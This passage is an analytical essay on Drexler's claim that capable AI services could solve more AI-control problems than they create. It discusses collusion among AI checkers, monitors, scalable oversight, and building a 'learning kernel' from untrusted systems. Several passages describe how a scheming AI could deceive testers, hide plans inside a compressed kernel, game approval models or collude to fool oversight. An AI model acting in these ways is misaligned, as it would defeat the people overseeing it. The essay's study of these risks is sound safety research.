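# Whether advanced AI systems could solve more AI-control problems than they create

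## The claim and the ideas it rests on

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from doing serious harm. Researchers still disagree about whether more capable AI will make that work easier or harder. A capable system could test other systems for flaws, monitor them in use and propose better designs, but people would also have to control that system.

Drexler (2019) makes the claim in the heading of section 26.8 of *Reframing Superintelligence*: "SI-level systems could solve more AI-control problems than they create". "SI-level" is short for superintelligent-level, meaning better at a task than any human expert. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer who first became known for his writing on nanotechnology, wrote the report of about two hundred pages at the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research institute of the University of Oxford. One of its central ideas is a way to get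 trustworthy answers from AI systems that nobody trusts individually. Drexler traces this idea to a conversation around 1990 with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who chaired his doctoral committee and told him to write it up.

An AI-control problem here means any difficulty in getting an AI system to do what people intend and not cause serious harm. Drexler's chapter doesn't define the term, but this broad reading fits his usage, because elsewhere he treats predictable, constrained behaviour as the foundation of AI control. "AI control" has since also become the name of a narrower research programme on safeguards that should hold even if an AI system is working against the people who run it.

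Only three sentences follow the heading. In the first, Drexler urges readers to consider how superintelligent-level abilities might help with the problems that superintelligence raises. In the second, he asserts that there is "no barrier" to using AI on problems of AI control, because deceptive collusion, in which several AI systems jointly mislead the people who rely on them to check one another, would need "peculiar and fragile preconditions". In the third, which is in brackets, he attributes the appeal of "us vs. them" pictures of AI to a sort of tribalism that people project onto machines.

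This is a thin defence of the heading's broad claim. Drexler doesn't compare the number of problems AI would solve with the number it would create. His one reason, that collusion is unlikely, supports the weaker claim that people can get useful help from AI on control, which could be true even if AI created more problems than it solved. In the summary at the start of the chapter, he words the claim differently again, writing that superintelligent-level services "can help solve (rather than create)" control problems. He also uses "could" in the heading, describing what he thought people could achieve if they developed AI sensibly, without predicting that they would.

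In Chapter 26, Drexler uses engineering design as a concrete example of planning. People will want an AI design service that can discuss what to build, explore candidate designs, predict how each would perform and explain its proposals. A system with those abilities models the outside world, makes plans and talks to people, which is close to the standard description of a dangerous AI. Drexler divides the job among components. One turns conversation and sketches into a rough concept, and another turns the concept into technical specifications. A core process then generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the specifications. Designs go through AI-assisted screening and comparison with rival designs before anyone builds them. No component has the task of improving itself or steering the world at large towards some outcome.

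People stay involved throughout, because good design includes finding out what they want. Right after the three sentences, Drexler lists ways AI could strengthen human oversight. This list is the closest the chapter comes to naming control problems that AI would solve. A model that predicts what people approve and disapprove of could flag considerations a designer had overlooked or reject options with predictable bad side effects. Other services could ask users what they intend, report possible failures to users and regulators, and monitor systems after release. Much of this is what researchers call scalable oversight, meaning methods that let people or weaker AI systems judge work they could not judge unaided. The problems on the list are mostly misunderstanding and inattention, which are real problems but not the ones that made people afraid of superintelligence.

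### One agent and an unprepared world

Those fears go back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that a machine better than people at designing machines would design still better ones, setting off an "intelligence explosion". Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed the institute where Drexler worked, gave the best-known version of the argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He describes the control problem there as "the problem of how to control what the superintelligence would do" (quoted in Agar, 2016, *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*).

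In this scenario, researchers build a system with fairly modest general ability but a particular talent for programming and AI research. The system improves itself, and because the improved version is better at making improvements, the next round goes faster. Within a short time, its abilities far exceed those of any person. Its actions then depend on its goals, and Bostrom argued that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, which he named the orthogonality thesis. Even a goal that sounds kind may lead to harm. A system with the goal of making people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent smiles.

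In this argument, the harm comes from a system pursuing its goals, not from malice. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, bases its short statement of the control problem on side effects. Many tasks go better with more physical resources, and a superintelligent system could be very effective at acquiring resources that people would rather use for something else. Bostrom added that such a system would have reason to remove threats to itself and its goals, and that people might be among the threats.

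In these debates, an agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing its own actions. Bostrom's superintelligence is an agent that has very large goals and that nobody can stop. It might also do what researchers now call scheming, which is secretly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. A scheming system could behave well for as long as that served its purpose, so the usual remedy of testing before release would be much less reassuring.

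Drexler points out that in the classic scenarios, the agent arrives in a world with no other strong AI, so people face it with only human brains and ordinary software. This more or less rules out help from AI by assumption, because the only AI able to help is the one people are worried about.

The philosopher Agar had made a related complaint three years before Drexler's report appeared. He thought Bostrom had set up a contest between human and superhuman cunning in which every human move was bound to fail. Anyone who accepted that set-up, he thought, should conclude that people ought to abandon AI altogether, whereas Bostrom asked only for delay. Agar compared the control problem to extending the range of electric cars. In both cases, he thought, nobody has the solution yet but everyone knows roughly where it will come from, and for control it will come from progress in AI. He expected AI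 to gain the ability to act in the world gradually. His example was Watson, the IBM computer that beat the human champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 and could name New Zealand's second-largest city but could not plan a trip there.

The idea that AI progress would solve the problems it creates was in print before 2019. Agar's comparison with batteries seems weaker than his argument needed, because anyone can plot a car's range on one charge from year to year, and it is far from obvious what the corresponding number for control would be. His case also rested on what AI could not yet do, whereas Drexler's rests on what AI could do, provided that people organise it in a certain way.

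### Many bounded services

Drexler's approach was to develop AI as services, which he defines as "tasks performed to serve a client", where the client may be a person or another piece of software. In a 2018 talk in London, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, he added that a service does something that someone supposedly wants, "in bounded time with bounded resources". A superintelligent-level service is then a bounded task that an AI system does better than any human expert could. This definition doesn't require the system to have goals of its own.

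His standard example is machine translation. The system takes a text in one language, produces a text in another, and is then finished. Mathematically, the translator is a function from strings of characters to strings of characters. Yet the knowledge that would improve it has no obvious limit. A good translator of chemistry textbooks understands chemistry, and a good translator of novels understands people's motives. By 2016, Google's researchers had trained a single network to translate in both directions for twelve language pairs, and sentences with the same meaning produced similar internal patterns in it across languages. The network had in effect learned something about meaning, while its task was still translation. Nobody had needed to define translation formally, because the training examples and the scoring of results specified the task well enough.

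In Drexler's view such a system could know practically everything about the world and still not be an agent. The example does what he needs it to do, which is to show that great ability and open-ended goals are separable. It does not show how often they will come apart in practice, and Drexler concedes that the range of tasks resembling translation in this respect is an open question. (The example has also aged a little. Many people now get their translations from general-purpose models that developers also run as agents.)

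Drexler argues that a collection of AI services could substitute for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can learn to do anything a person can, because the collection can include the service of developing new services. If AI gradually automates all human tasks, it will also automate AI research and development, which consists of human tasks. Anyone who needs a new capability can then have it built to order. Drexler calls the end point comprehensive AI services. He divides the development work into jobs such as interpreting requests, proposing designs, testing the results and upgrading systems based on users' experience, each of which is also a service.

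The result partly resembles Good's explosion in that better AI helps produce better AI, but the improvement takes place in a shared stock of tools and methods, not in a single system that rewrites itself. Drexler compares this with ordinary engineering, in which a product does not contain the factory that made it. A released version of a translation system can be a fixed object that engineers test at length, while the learning that produced it can happen elsewhere, on data from many copies. In 2019 he could already cite automated searches that had found better neural-network designs than human specialists had. He conceded that people would keep supplying the fundamental ideas "for some time to come".

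This world would still contain agents. A self-driving car plans and acts, so it counts as an agent on almost anyone's definition, and Drexler expected customers to want many such limited agents. In the 2018 talk he admitted that the word has no sharp definition. He denied that anyone needs a single all-purpose agent to get the benefits of superintelligence. For large decisions, he expected leaders to ask AI services for options and then choose among them, partly because leaders do not like giving up power. *Summary of Eric Drexler's work on reframing AI safety*, an outside digest from 2017 of an earlier version of the report, is "fairly sceptical" on this point.

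If the services come first, the world will already have superintelligent-level advice, design and security work by the time anyone builds a powerful open-ended agent. The claim in section 26.8 depends on this order, because people trying to control a dangerous system could then use those services.

### What Drexler concedes

Drexler titled section 12.10 "CAIS affordances mitigate but do not solve AGI-control problems". CAIS stands for comprehensive AI services, and the affordances are the options that the model gives engineers, such as separate components that they can test one at a time. He reasoned that a set of services that can build anything can also build a general-purpose agent of the kind that Bostrom feared, so progress in services makes such an agent easier to build. Many people want to build one, and Drexler thought it likely that somebody would, "unless actively prevented". He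 hoped that superintelligent-level help with understanding and solving the control problem would leave people in a much better position when that happened.

In the same section he writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. This may be the more damaging admission, because a developer who keeps giving a service longer tasks and more freedom could turn it into an unsafe agent without reaching a clear point at which to stop. Drexler proposes research into the conditions that make AI systems risky, which in effect concedes that the services model has an unsolved control problem at the boundary between services and agents.

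In Chapter 14, "The AI-services model brings ample risks", Drexler added that agents built with the help of services could pose catastrophic or even existential risks if people fail to direct or constrain them properly. Criminals and hostile governments could use the same services in ways he did not claim to foresee. He also worried about products that please the people they harm. People were already using AI to make games more addictive and to tune messages for appeal regardless of truth. He doubted that this problem had a tractable answer, since it involves values and politics as much as engineering. He raised the same worry in the design chapter, just before the section on solving more problems than AI creates, where he wrote that systems that give people what they think they want can still do great damage.

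The risk most relevant to the services model is that connected services might together begin to behave like an agent that nobody designed. Drexler thought this problem would be easier for engineers to solve than confining a single self-modifying superintelligence, and he may well be right, but he proposed it as a subject for further study. He considered it particularly difficult to manage adaptive systems that people deliberately build to pursue open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible.

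So by Drexler's own account, capable AI creates many control problems, and the dispute is about whether it solves more. When he wrote about collusion, he was answering the "familiar objection" that people have no good reason to trust a superintelligent-level system's advice about control until they know how to control such a system, and that any other systems they use to check the advice may join in the deception. Critics who take this view hold that any AI system capable enough to really help with control creates control problems of its own that outweigh the help.

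## What it means to solve more problems than are created

Drexler and these critics could both be right. An AI system could solve twelve small control problems but create three large ones, and so do more harm than good despite solving more problems than it created. The answer depends a good deal on how people measure "more", and Drexler doesn't specify a measure.

### Numbers, harm and timing

The simplest measure is a count of problems solved and created, but it ignores severity. Suppose an AI system solves twelve control problems that are minor misunderstandings, each with a severity of 1 on some scale of harm, and creates three serious ones, each with a severity of 10. It has solved more problems than it created, yet it has removed 12 units of harm and added 30. Conversely, a system that solved one problem of severity 40 and created twenty of severity 1 would do badly on the count, but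 people should still want it because it would remove more harm than it added.

A count also depends on how people divide up the problems. "The system misunderstands its users" could be one problem or fifty. Software engineers can use bug reports as a rough unit, but AI control has no agreed unit, so people on either side could probably get the count they want by choosing how to divide the problems.

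A better measure is expected harm, which is the severity of each problem multiplied by its likelihood. By this measure, a system solves more than it creates if it removes more expected harm than it adds. This is closer to what critics mean when they say that the new problems outweigh the help. Expected harm is much harder to measure, though, and how to estimate it is a separate question.

Even a good estimate of total harm can mislead people who ignore the order of events. Suppose that an AI system causes 10 units of harm in its fourth year and removes 30 from its sixth year onwards. It seems to remove 20 more units than it causes. But if the harm in the fourth year is permanent loss of control over a powerful agent, the later benefits may never arrive. In that case, the outcome depends on whether AI helps people reach a safe state before a failure that they cannot reverse. An estimate of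 expected harm can include this by weighting later benefits by the chance that people will still be in a position to receive them, but this step is easy to forget.

Drexler seems to have had something like a safe state in mind. In section 12.10, he imagines general-purpose agents emerging in a world "potentially stabilized" by security uses of superintelligent-level AI. "The balance" here therefore means the control problems that capable AI helps solve compared with those it creates. This comparison gives more weight to severe problems and takes into account which problems come first.

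### When each solution brings new problems

Fixing one control problem may cause another. For example, if people use an AI system to monitor other AI systems, they also have to check whether the monitor is reliable. A simple model, invented for illustration and not as a forecast, shows why the rate at which fixes cause new problems matters.

Start with P problems, and suppose that each solution brings r new problems on average. Solving the first P problems brings rP more. Solving those brings r²P, and so on. If r is below 1, each round is smaller than the one before, and the total number of solutions is

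P + rP + r²P + … = P / (1 − r)

With P = 20 and r = 0.6, people need 50 solutions. With r = 0.9 they need 200, and with r = 0.99 they need 2,000. When r is exactly 1, every round is as large as the one before and the work never ends. Above 1, the rounds grow. (If the number of new problems varies by chance, a lucky run may end the work even then, but the expected total is still infinite.)

If solving a problem creates r new ones on average, and r is below 1, people who finish the work will have solved more problems than they created. Starting with 20 problems, they solve 50 and create 30 when r is 0.6, and they solve 200 and create 180 when r is 0.9. The margin is 20 in both cases because it equals the number of problems they started with. Solving more problems than are created means that the work can end, but the margin doesn't show how much work is needed, which is four times as much in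 the second case.

Nobody knows what r is for AI control. Software maintenance offers a rough comparison, because programmers keep records of their mistakes. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, by Yin, Yuan and colleagues, examines fixes in Linux, two other open-source operating systems and a commercial one. Of the sampled fixes for bugs found after release, at least 14.8% to 24.4% were wrong and affected users. If each wrong fix left exactly one more bug to deal with, r would be about 0.15 to 0.24, and 20 bugs would take about 23 to 26 fixes. For concurrency bugs, in which parts of a program running at the same time interfere with one another, 39% of fixes were wrong, so on the same assumption 20 bugs would take about 33 fixes.

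These figures are well below 1, but AI control may be harder. Yin and colleagues found that the people who wrote and reviewed the wrong fixes usually did not know enough about the code, and that developers who had never touched the relevant files made 27% of the wrong fixes. People understand the inside of a large AI model much less well than programmers understand source code. A scheming AI system might also try to hide its flaws, a problem that programmers fixing an operating system don't face.

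Sometimes fixing one bug causes another, and the repairs form a chain. *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux* (Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) examined 1,579 regression bugs, in which a change to the code breaks a feature that used to work. In one case, a change meant to fix start-up failures in graphics memory caused crashes. The repair for the crashes made the software misjudge the memory size on an older chipset, and the repair for that introduced a third bug. Fixing all three took 290 days, and a developer wrote that he wanted to avoid "a regression fix for a regression fix for a regression fix". On average, bugs on such chains took about 2.4 times as long to fix as isolated ones.

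The formula has a precedent in the mathematics of software testing. In *Effect of Introduction of Fault and Imperfect Debugging on Release Time*, Kapur, Gupta and colleagues (2008) modeled repairs that each work with probability *p* and otherwise leave the fault in place. A program that starts with *a* faults then produces *a*/*p* failures in the long run, which is the same formula with *r* = 1 − *p*. They noted that an earlier model, in which repairs always work but sometimes add new faults, is mathematically equivalent. They also assumed that the cost of testing rises without limit as repairs approach perfection. In their worked example, the cheapest of the success rates they listed was 0.85. So *r* is partly a choice, and developers can lower it by paying for more careful work, though at some point the extra care costs more than it saves.

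The illustration leaves out severity. An r of 0.6 is not reassuring if the 30 new problems are worse than the original 20. But the new problems may also be milder. Xiao and colleagues found that the first bug was the hardest to fix in 71% of the Linux chains.

It also leaves out time. Suppose that people, with AI help, solve five problems a year, and that each year of unfinished work carries a 2% chance of irreversible failure. With r = 0.6, the work takes ten years, and they have about an 82% chance of finishing it safely. With r = 0.9, it takes forty years, and the chance falls to about 45%. If faster AI help raised the pace to twenty solutions a year, the work would take ten years even with r = 0.9, as long as working faster didn't raise r. The value of r could also change from one generation of AI models to the next.

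Unnoticed problems may be the most serious omission. Suppose r is really 1, but people notice only half of the new problems and so think r is 0.5. After 40 solutions their list will be empty and they will appear to have succeeded, but 20 unnoticed problems will remain, as many problems as they started with.

### Compared with what?

People who disagree about whether AI helps with control are often making different comparisons. Some compare a world that has superintelligent-level systems to one that doesn't. Others assume the systems exist and ask whether to use them for one more piece of safety work. A third group compares ways of building the systems, such as many bounded services versus one general agent.

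A world without superintelligent-level systems has a large advantage because it avoids all the control problems those systems bring. If "AI" means all AI, Drexler's claim can't be true if we count problems, because every AI-control problem comes from some AI system, and AI as a whole can't solve more of them than it has created. The claim makes sense only if superintelligent-level systems solve problems created by other AI systems, such as today's weaker models or the dangerous agents that Drexler expected somebody to build.

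Doing without such systems also has drawbacks, though they are not control problems. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in his own name, roughly estimates them. He puts the average person's chance of dying in a given year at 0.75%, and the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from something other than AI, such as nuclear war, at 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both risks, he reckons, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks this is quite easy to achieve for some years, though maybe not for decades.

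Bostrom is less willing to wait. By Carlsmith's account, Bostrom argued in 2026 that if only people now alive count, it is worth delaying superintelligence by a few years at most. This holds even if the starting risk of death from superintelligence is as high as 99%, because the value of waiting depends on how fast the risk falls during the delay. Both calculations can favour building a system that creates more control problems than it solves, if its other benefits are large enough.

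The calculation changes once the systems exist. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a world without them faces 5 units of expected harm and a world with them faces 50, and that using them to look for flaws in other AI systems would reduce the 50 to 40. Someone who thinks building them was a terrible mistake should still want to use them this way, because it prevents 10 units of expected harm, even though the remaining harm is 35 units more than if nobody had built them.

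Carlsmith takes a similar position, though he is less hostile to building. He thinks automated alignment research, in which AI agents do most of the research on making AI systems behave as intended, is very important because human researchers are too few and too slow. In an earlier essay, *AI for AI safety*, he argued for directing the work of the most capable AI systems towards safety. He also thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably be slowing AI development a good deal. These views are compatible because automated researchers also need time.

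Much of Drexler's argument for his claim is about using systems that people already have. In section 14.4 he suggests using AI services for "risk-mitigating differential technology development", which means advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. In section 29.5 he argues that security services could have far greater resources for planning, intelligence gathering and action than any hostile agent they faced. These are much stronger reasons to use capable services for safety than to build them in the first place.

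The phrase "they will exist anyway" also needs checking. Carlsmith gives an example with two rival countries. The chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Building first therefore lowers the risk by 10 percentage points if the rival is certain to rush, but raises it by 40 if the rival would hold back. Each country may then do best by copying the other, and a government that treats its rival's system as inevitable may help make it inevitable. The percentages are made up, but the same AI project can look like a safety measure or a disaster depending on what people assume others will do.

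The comparison between ways of building AI is probably the most favourable to Drexler. In Chapter 13 he writes that many of the questions first raised about a single general agent still arise for services, but in a "perhaps more tractable" setting. Suppose this is right and services create 30 units of harm where a single agent would create 80. Anyone choosing between them should choose services, even if services remove only 10 units of harm from elsewhere and so make matters worse overall. Carlsmith discusses a related 2025 proposal by the physicist Anthony Aguirre to build AI tools instead of systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability. Carlsmith suspects that such plans would lose more of AI's benefits than their supporters tend to hope.

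### What counts as a solution

"Solved" is about as vague as "more", because it may mean that a developer fixed a problem in one model, found a method that also works in every later model, or avoided the problem by not building the kind of system that has it. If developers have to repeat a fix for each of the next four models, a count could include five solutions to what most people would call one problem. Fixes can also go wrong later. In the Linux study, 68% of the chains that Xiao and colleagues found spanned more than one version.

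The first essay in Carlsmith's series on the alignment problem, roughly the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people intend, gives a more careful definition. Carlsmith begins with two goals, safety and benefits. Safety means avoiding a "loss of control" scenario, in which AI systems seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended, until they dominate the planet and people are powerless or dead. The systems don't have to be working together. Benefits means getting access to the main good things superintelligent AI could do, whether or not people choose to use it for them.

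Carlsmith counts the problem as solved only if people stay safe, get the benefits, build superintelligent agents, and become able to use those agents' main beneficial abilities safely. Any outcome without safety is a failure. In the other safe outcomes, people have "avoided" the problem if nobody builds superintelligent agents, or "handled" it if they build the agents but can use them safely only for, say, mathematics. He calls any outcome with both safety and benefits a "victory", and safety without the benefits a "costly non-failure".

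By these definitions, if people got everything they wanted from Drexler's services and never built a superintelligent agent, they would have avoided the alignment problem without solving it. This would still be a victory, because Carlsmith accepts that AI without agency, or with narrow abilities, might supply the main benefits. Avoidance reduces the number of problems people create without adding to the number they solve.

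By Carlsmith's standard, failure means something as severe as losing control of the planet, and most of the misunderstandings on Drexler's list fall far short of that. The requirements for a solution are also modest, since people need not know how to keep still more powerful systems safe or how to stay safe permanently. Carlsmith allows that one developer could solve the problem too late, when a dangerous system is already loose elsewhere or less careful rivals hold more power. In his later essay on restraint, he wants safety standards to apply again at each new level of capability, without assuming that anyone solves the problem permanently.

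Carlsmith hopes that safe superintelligent systems would help with the remaining work, including designing the next generation. One useful thing he says they might do is tell people that they cannot make that generation safe. Such a warning could prevent many control problems without solving any, if people believed it and stopped.

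## The argument that capable AI services would strengthen control

Drexler never lists the premises behind his heading, so readers have to collect them from several chapters. The full argument seems to need five:

1. Control problems yield to more problem-solving ability.
2. Strong AI services are available before, or without, uncontrolled agents of equal strength.
3. People can trust a group of AI systems that check one another, even if they can't trust any of them singly.
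4. People can tell good solutions from bad ones.
5. The AI systems that help bring fewer or lighter control problems than they remove.

Drexler mostly assumes that greater ability can solve control problems. He treats intelligence as the capacity to solve problems, and he observes that all the safety strategies examined so far have difficulties, which superintelligent-level help might ease. This is plausible for a problem like finding flaws in software, which better programmers do better. It is less plausible when the difficulty is something other than a lack of ability. If two companies cut their testing short because each fears that the other will release first, a brilliant AI tester would speed up the tests, but each company would still have the same fear. AI's contributions to safety so far are better evidence than either example.

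Drexler also argues that strong services can come before dangerous agents. In Bostrom's scenario, the system becomes good at improving AI before it can seize control, so at some stage developers have an excellent builder of AI and no system that could take over. In Chapter 11, Drexler proposes that they use the builder at that stage to speed up ordinary AI research and supply services. He shows that developers would have this opportunity, but not how long it would last or whether they would take it, and he writes that people "will (or readily could)" have the services first.

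Developments since 2019 have made this premise harder to defend. In his 2023 update, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler wrote that large language models (LLMs), which learn general abilities from huge amounts of text, were very different from anything he had expected. He conceded that general agents may be easier to build than he had thought. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay written more than four years after the report, similarly criticizes him for neglecting foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many tasks. Its author had got the impression from the report that people would train a new model from scratch for each task.

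### From "no barrier" to "more"

Drexler gives only one reason in section 26.8, that collusion is unlikely. This reason concerns the premise about AI systems checking one another, and it supports "no barrier" but not the "more" in his heading.

If more capable systems can solve control problems, and AI services arrive in time, check one another and produce work that people can judge, then people can get valuable help. But the services might still create more control problems than they solve. Only the premise that they would create fewer or less serious problems addresses this possibility, and it is so close to the argument's conclusion that anyone who doubts one will doubt the other. That premise therefore needs its own support.

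The best support is in Chapter 8, which Drexler doesn't cite in section 26.8. He argues there that strong optimisation, meaning a thorough search for the design that scores best, can make an AI system narrower. Suppose developers use this score:

score = value of the task − cost of resources − cost of side effects

An ability that doesn't help with the task uses resources without adding value, so optimisation tends to remove it. Drexler draws a comparison with vehicles, where a racing car is no use for carrying a busload of passengers. Similarly, he wrote, an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path. If he is right, a system optimised to find flaws in other AI systems would have little capacity for anything else, and so would create few control problems.

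This argument works best for systems that developers build for a single task. In the 2023 update, Drexler acknowledged that he had envisioned specialised systems providing specialised services, whereas one LLM can translate, answer medical questions and write code. He was encouraged by how easily developers can adapt such a model to a narrow role, but the adapted model may keep many abilities that the role doesn't need. He also noted that more capable models attract more demand, so more copies run and have more unintended effects.

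Drexler calls it "very nearly a tautology" that balanced use of powerful AI-development tools can make safe AI products cheaper to produce. That may be true, but people tend to make more of a product when it gets cheaper. If AI help halved the control problems in each new system but developers built three times as many systems, the total number of problems would rise by half. Drexler seems aware of this difficulty, since he writes in the same section that fast progress gives people more scope for bad choices and that cheaper safety does not guarantee a good outcome.

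In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, the computer scientist Jeff Clune makes a more recent case that self-improving AI could make AI development safer. He cites methods that he and his colleagues worked on, such as Rainbow Teaming and Automated Capability Discovery, which automatically find surprising abilities and failures in leading models so that developers can correct them. He also says that the benefits of superintelligence outweigh the risks, but he mainly means benefits like material abundance and cures for diseases. He too doesn't compare the control problems that self-improving AI would solve with those it would create. Clune has an obvious interest in the answer because he co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, which works on self-improving AI, although he has also warned about the risks for years.

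### The services Drexler proposes

Drexler is more persuasive about particular jobs for AI than about whether AI would solve more control problems than it creates. In his basic arrangement, developers build several different AI systems that compete to solve the same problem. Separate AI critics look for faults in each proposal, and people compare the proposals that survive. Every system starts each problem from the same fixed state, with no memory of earlier problems. Drexler points out that engineers already compare rival designs and submit them to independent review, and he thinks these practices would still work with superintelligent systems. But they depend on independent reviewers, and AI systems might collude or make the same mistakes.

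In this arrangement, any one critic could expose a misleading proposal, which is a reason to have many critics, but more critics also raise more false alarms. If each of twenty critics wrongly objects to 5% of sound proposals, independently of the others, only about 36% of sound proposals (0.95²⁰) get through without an objection. Somebody has to decide which objections are right, so the arrangement still relies on people being able to tell good work from bad.

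Drexler also wants to remove the incentive for AI advisers to mislead people. Suppose advice is worth 10 if clients follow it, and they follow it half the time. If developers optimise the adviser for actual results, its expected score is 5, and it could raise this to 9 by exaggerating so that clients follow the advice 90% of the time. Developers could instead score the adviser on how well things would go if clients followed the advice. It would then score 10 whether or not it exaggerates. Drexler's worry about products that please the people they harm would remain, because competition may still reward appealing advice.

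Developers could train a model to predict human approval and disapproval using news, history, fiction, court records and advice columns, which contain a huge number of actions and people's opinions of them. They could then invite the public to find cases the model gets wrong. A planning system that used the model while working on a cure for cancer, for example, should reject any plan that involves kidnapping people for experiments, even if nobody had thought to forbid kidnapping. When the model predicts that people would care about an action but cannot reliably predict whether they would approve, the system could ask someone. By 2023, Drexler thought LLMs already provided such models.

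An approval model can evaluate only the consequences that the planner predicts, and people often disagree about what is acceptable. Drexler thinks the criteria may be fairly straightforward for self-driving cars but intractable for tasks with broad effects on human affairs. A system can also predict what people would approve of without acting accordingly. Drexler's 2023 update describes the benefit for a system that "at least attempts to serve humans", but a scheming system could use the same predictions to make its plans look acceptable.

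For systems already in use, Drexler wants AI monitors that can intervene as well as give warnings, and he wants developers to pool what they learn from all copies of a system. If there are N copies, and developers promptly correct the cause of each new error in all of them, the chance that a particular copy runs into a given error is at most 1 in N. With 10,000 self-driving cars, each car's chance is at most 1 in 10,000. This protects each passenger very well, but the error still happens once, which is too often if the error is permanent loss of control over a powerful agent.

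Monitors would have more evidence if they could read a model's internal representations, the patterns of numbers in which it holds information. People usually can't interpret these patterns directly, so Drexler suggests training a second network to extract a particular kind of information from them. If the second network can use the numbers to recognise images, they must contain information about images, and if it can't, they probably don't. He limits this method to representations that are not "adversarially opaque", which seems to exclude the scheming systems that people would most like to read.

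He also suggests monitoring which services a system uses. A system that organises food production has good reason to use services for preparing and delivering food, but using a service for making neurotoxins should trigger a warning. This monitoring gets harder if a single general model does all the work internally, because there are fewer requests to monitor.

Drexler's most ambitious proposal is to prepare security services before a dangerous agent appears. First, "red teams" of AI systems look for ways to attack in simulations, and "blue teams" design defences. The simulations give the attackers an advantage in quality but the defenders far greater resources, so that the resulting defences have a wide safety margin. People then deploy these defences early, using surveillance to estimate the most that untrusted parties could physically do and keeping enough resources ready to stop them.

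This plan doesn't depend on knowing how to give a superintelligent agent the right goals, but powerful and mutually suspicious governments would have to accept the same security system. Drexler admits that his sketch raises more questions than he can explore. The premise about fewer or lighter problems is also hard to establish, because an AI security service that can watch and restrain everyone else would be among the worst systems to lose control of.

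### A safe learner from an untrusted system

In the cases discussed so far, developers could build the services without first building something dangerous. In Chapter 30, Drexler considers a much harder case, in which the ability to develop powerful AI is tied to opaque, self-improving systems that nobody trusts. He proposes using such systems to produce a "learning kernel", a compact program that can learn a very wide range of tasks but starts with almost no knowledge of the world. *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) gives an earlier, fuller version of the idea. MDL stands for minimum description length, and a program's description length is roughly the number of bits needed to specify it.

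Taken together, the two versions involve these steps:

1. Developers keep copies of earlier systems. They return to one from before the danger arose and repeat its development with different training data, tasks and limits on resources.
2. They make the resulting systems compete to write the best learning kernel.
3. They test each kernel by training it on tasks such as translation, robot control, spacecraft design and theorem proving. A kernel passes if it can produce systems that do all the tasks well enough.
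4. Among the kernels that pass, they choose the one with the lowest value of *aL* + *bR*. Here *L* is the kernel's length in bits, *R* is the computing resources it uses in learning the tasks, and *a* and *b* are weights that make length count heavily.
5. They train copies of the winner as specialists, giving each one only selected information. They can then compress the specialists again to remove anything their jobs don't require.

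Drexler expects compression to remove dangerous content because facts take up space. A kernel doesn't need a Chinese dictionary to learn Chinese, and including one would make it longer. Nor could it reconstruct the dictionary without data, because it would have no basis for guessing Chinese rather than English, Klingon or Chicomuceltec. The same reasoning applies to history, geography and most of biology. The kernel should retain roughly the content of mathematics, logic, statistics and computer science. A detailed plan for acting in the outside world depends on facts about that world, so compression should remove it too.

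An untrusted system might hide a plan inside parts of the kernel that do useful work. Drexler replies that the compression process could replace those parts with new, simpler ones: "Needlessly complex structures need not be understood to be discarded." This is a good reply if the system doing the compression is trying to make the kernel as short as possible. But an untrusted system writes the kernel, and no general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a given job, so developers can only choose the shortest one they have seen.

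Competition helps if an honest system is about as skilled as a dishonest one. Suppose the best kernel from an honest system is 1,000,000 bits long, while a more skilled scheming system can do the same job in 990,000. The scheming system could add 5,000 bits of its own choosing and still produce the shorter kernel. The way developers measure length could also hide complexity. Drexler suggests that a description might refer by number to packaged, opaque algorithms in a library. If so, a very short description could bring in a large component that nobody understands.

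His main protection is returning to an early copy, so that the systems writing the kernels are not yet working against people. If developers know which copy is early enough, they have removed much of the danger before compression begins. Otherwise, they may be trusting the sort of system they were trying to avoid.

Even a kernel with nothing hidden in it could become dangerous after training. A detailed plan needs many facts, but a general tendency to acquire resources might need very few bits or develop entirely during training. Drexler suggests strategic planning as one of the test tasks, so the kernel must be able to learn strategy. He also notes that AI researchers already develop fairly compact learning kernels, namely network designs and training algorithms, which gain their knowledge through training. LLMs come from such programs. In the 2023 update, Drexler wrote that LLMs can readily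 "propose plans for world conquest", depending on how people prompt them. The training programs contained no such plans, and the models learned what they needed from human writing.

The remaining safeguard is to control what each specialist learns. This could work well for a system that designs aircraft, which doesn't need to know about politics. But Drexler admits that when a system has informal knowledge of the world, it may be extremely hard to judge how much else it could infer. He also writes that his techniques "cannot ensure safety" by themselves, because people could combine specialists into a system with effectively unconstrained abilities. Some of the services that would help most with control, such as predicting human approval or planning defences against hostile groups, need the broad knowledge of people and the world that compression is supposed to remove.

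## Whether AI systems set to check one another would collude or err together

Nearly every service Drexler proposes relies on AI systems checking one another's work. If the checkers secretly cooperate, or all overlook the same faults, people lose most of this protection and may not notice.

Drexler defends the arrangement in section 20, "Collusion among superintelligent oracles can readily be avoided". An oracle, in Bostrom's usage, is an AI system that only answers questions. Drexler supposes that any oracle might lie in pursuit of a goal that nobody gave it, and asks whether people could still get honest answers from a group of them. He assumes that developers can build systems that answer at a superintelligent level and can control what information reaches them.

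### What helps or hinders collusion

Drexler lists five conditions that make collusion easier, along with their opposites, and five features of what he calls a natural architecture for solving problems. In a later version of the section, he added a sixth condition, about communication. He reprinted that version with comments from 2025 in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*.

| | Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder | The "natural" design |
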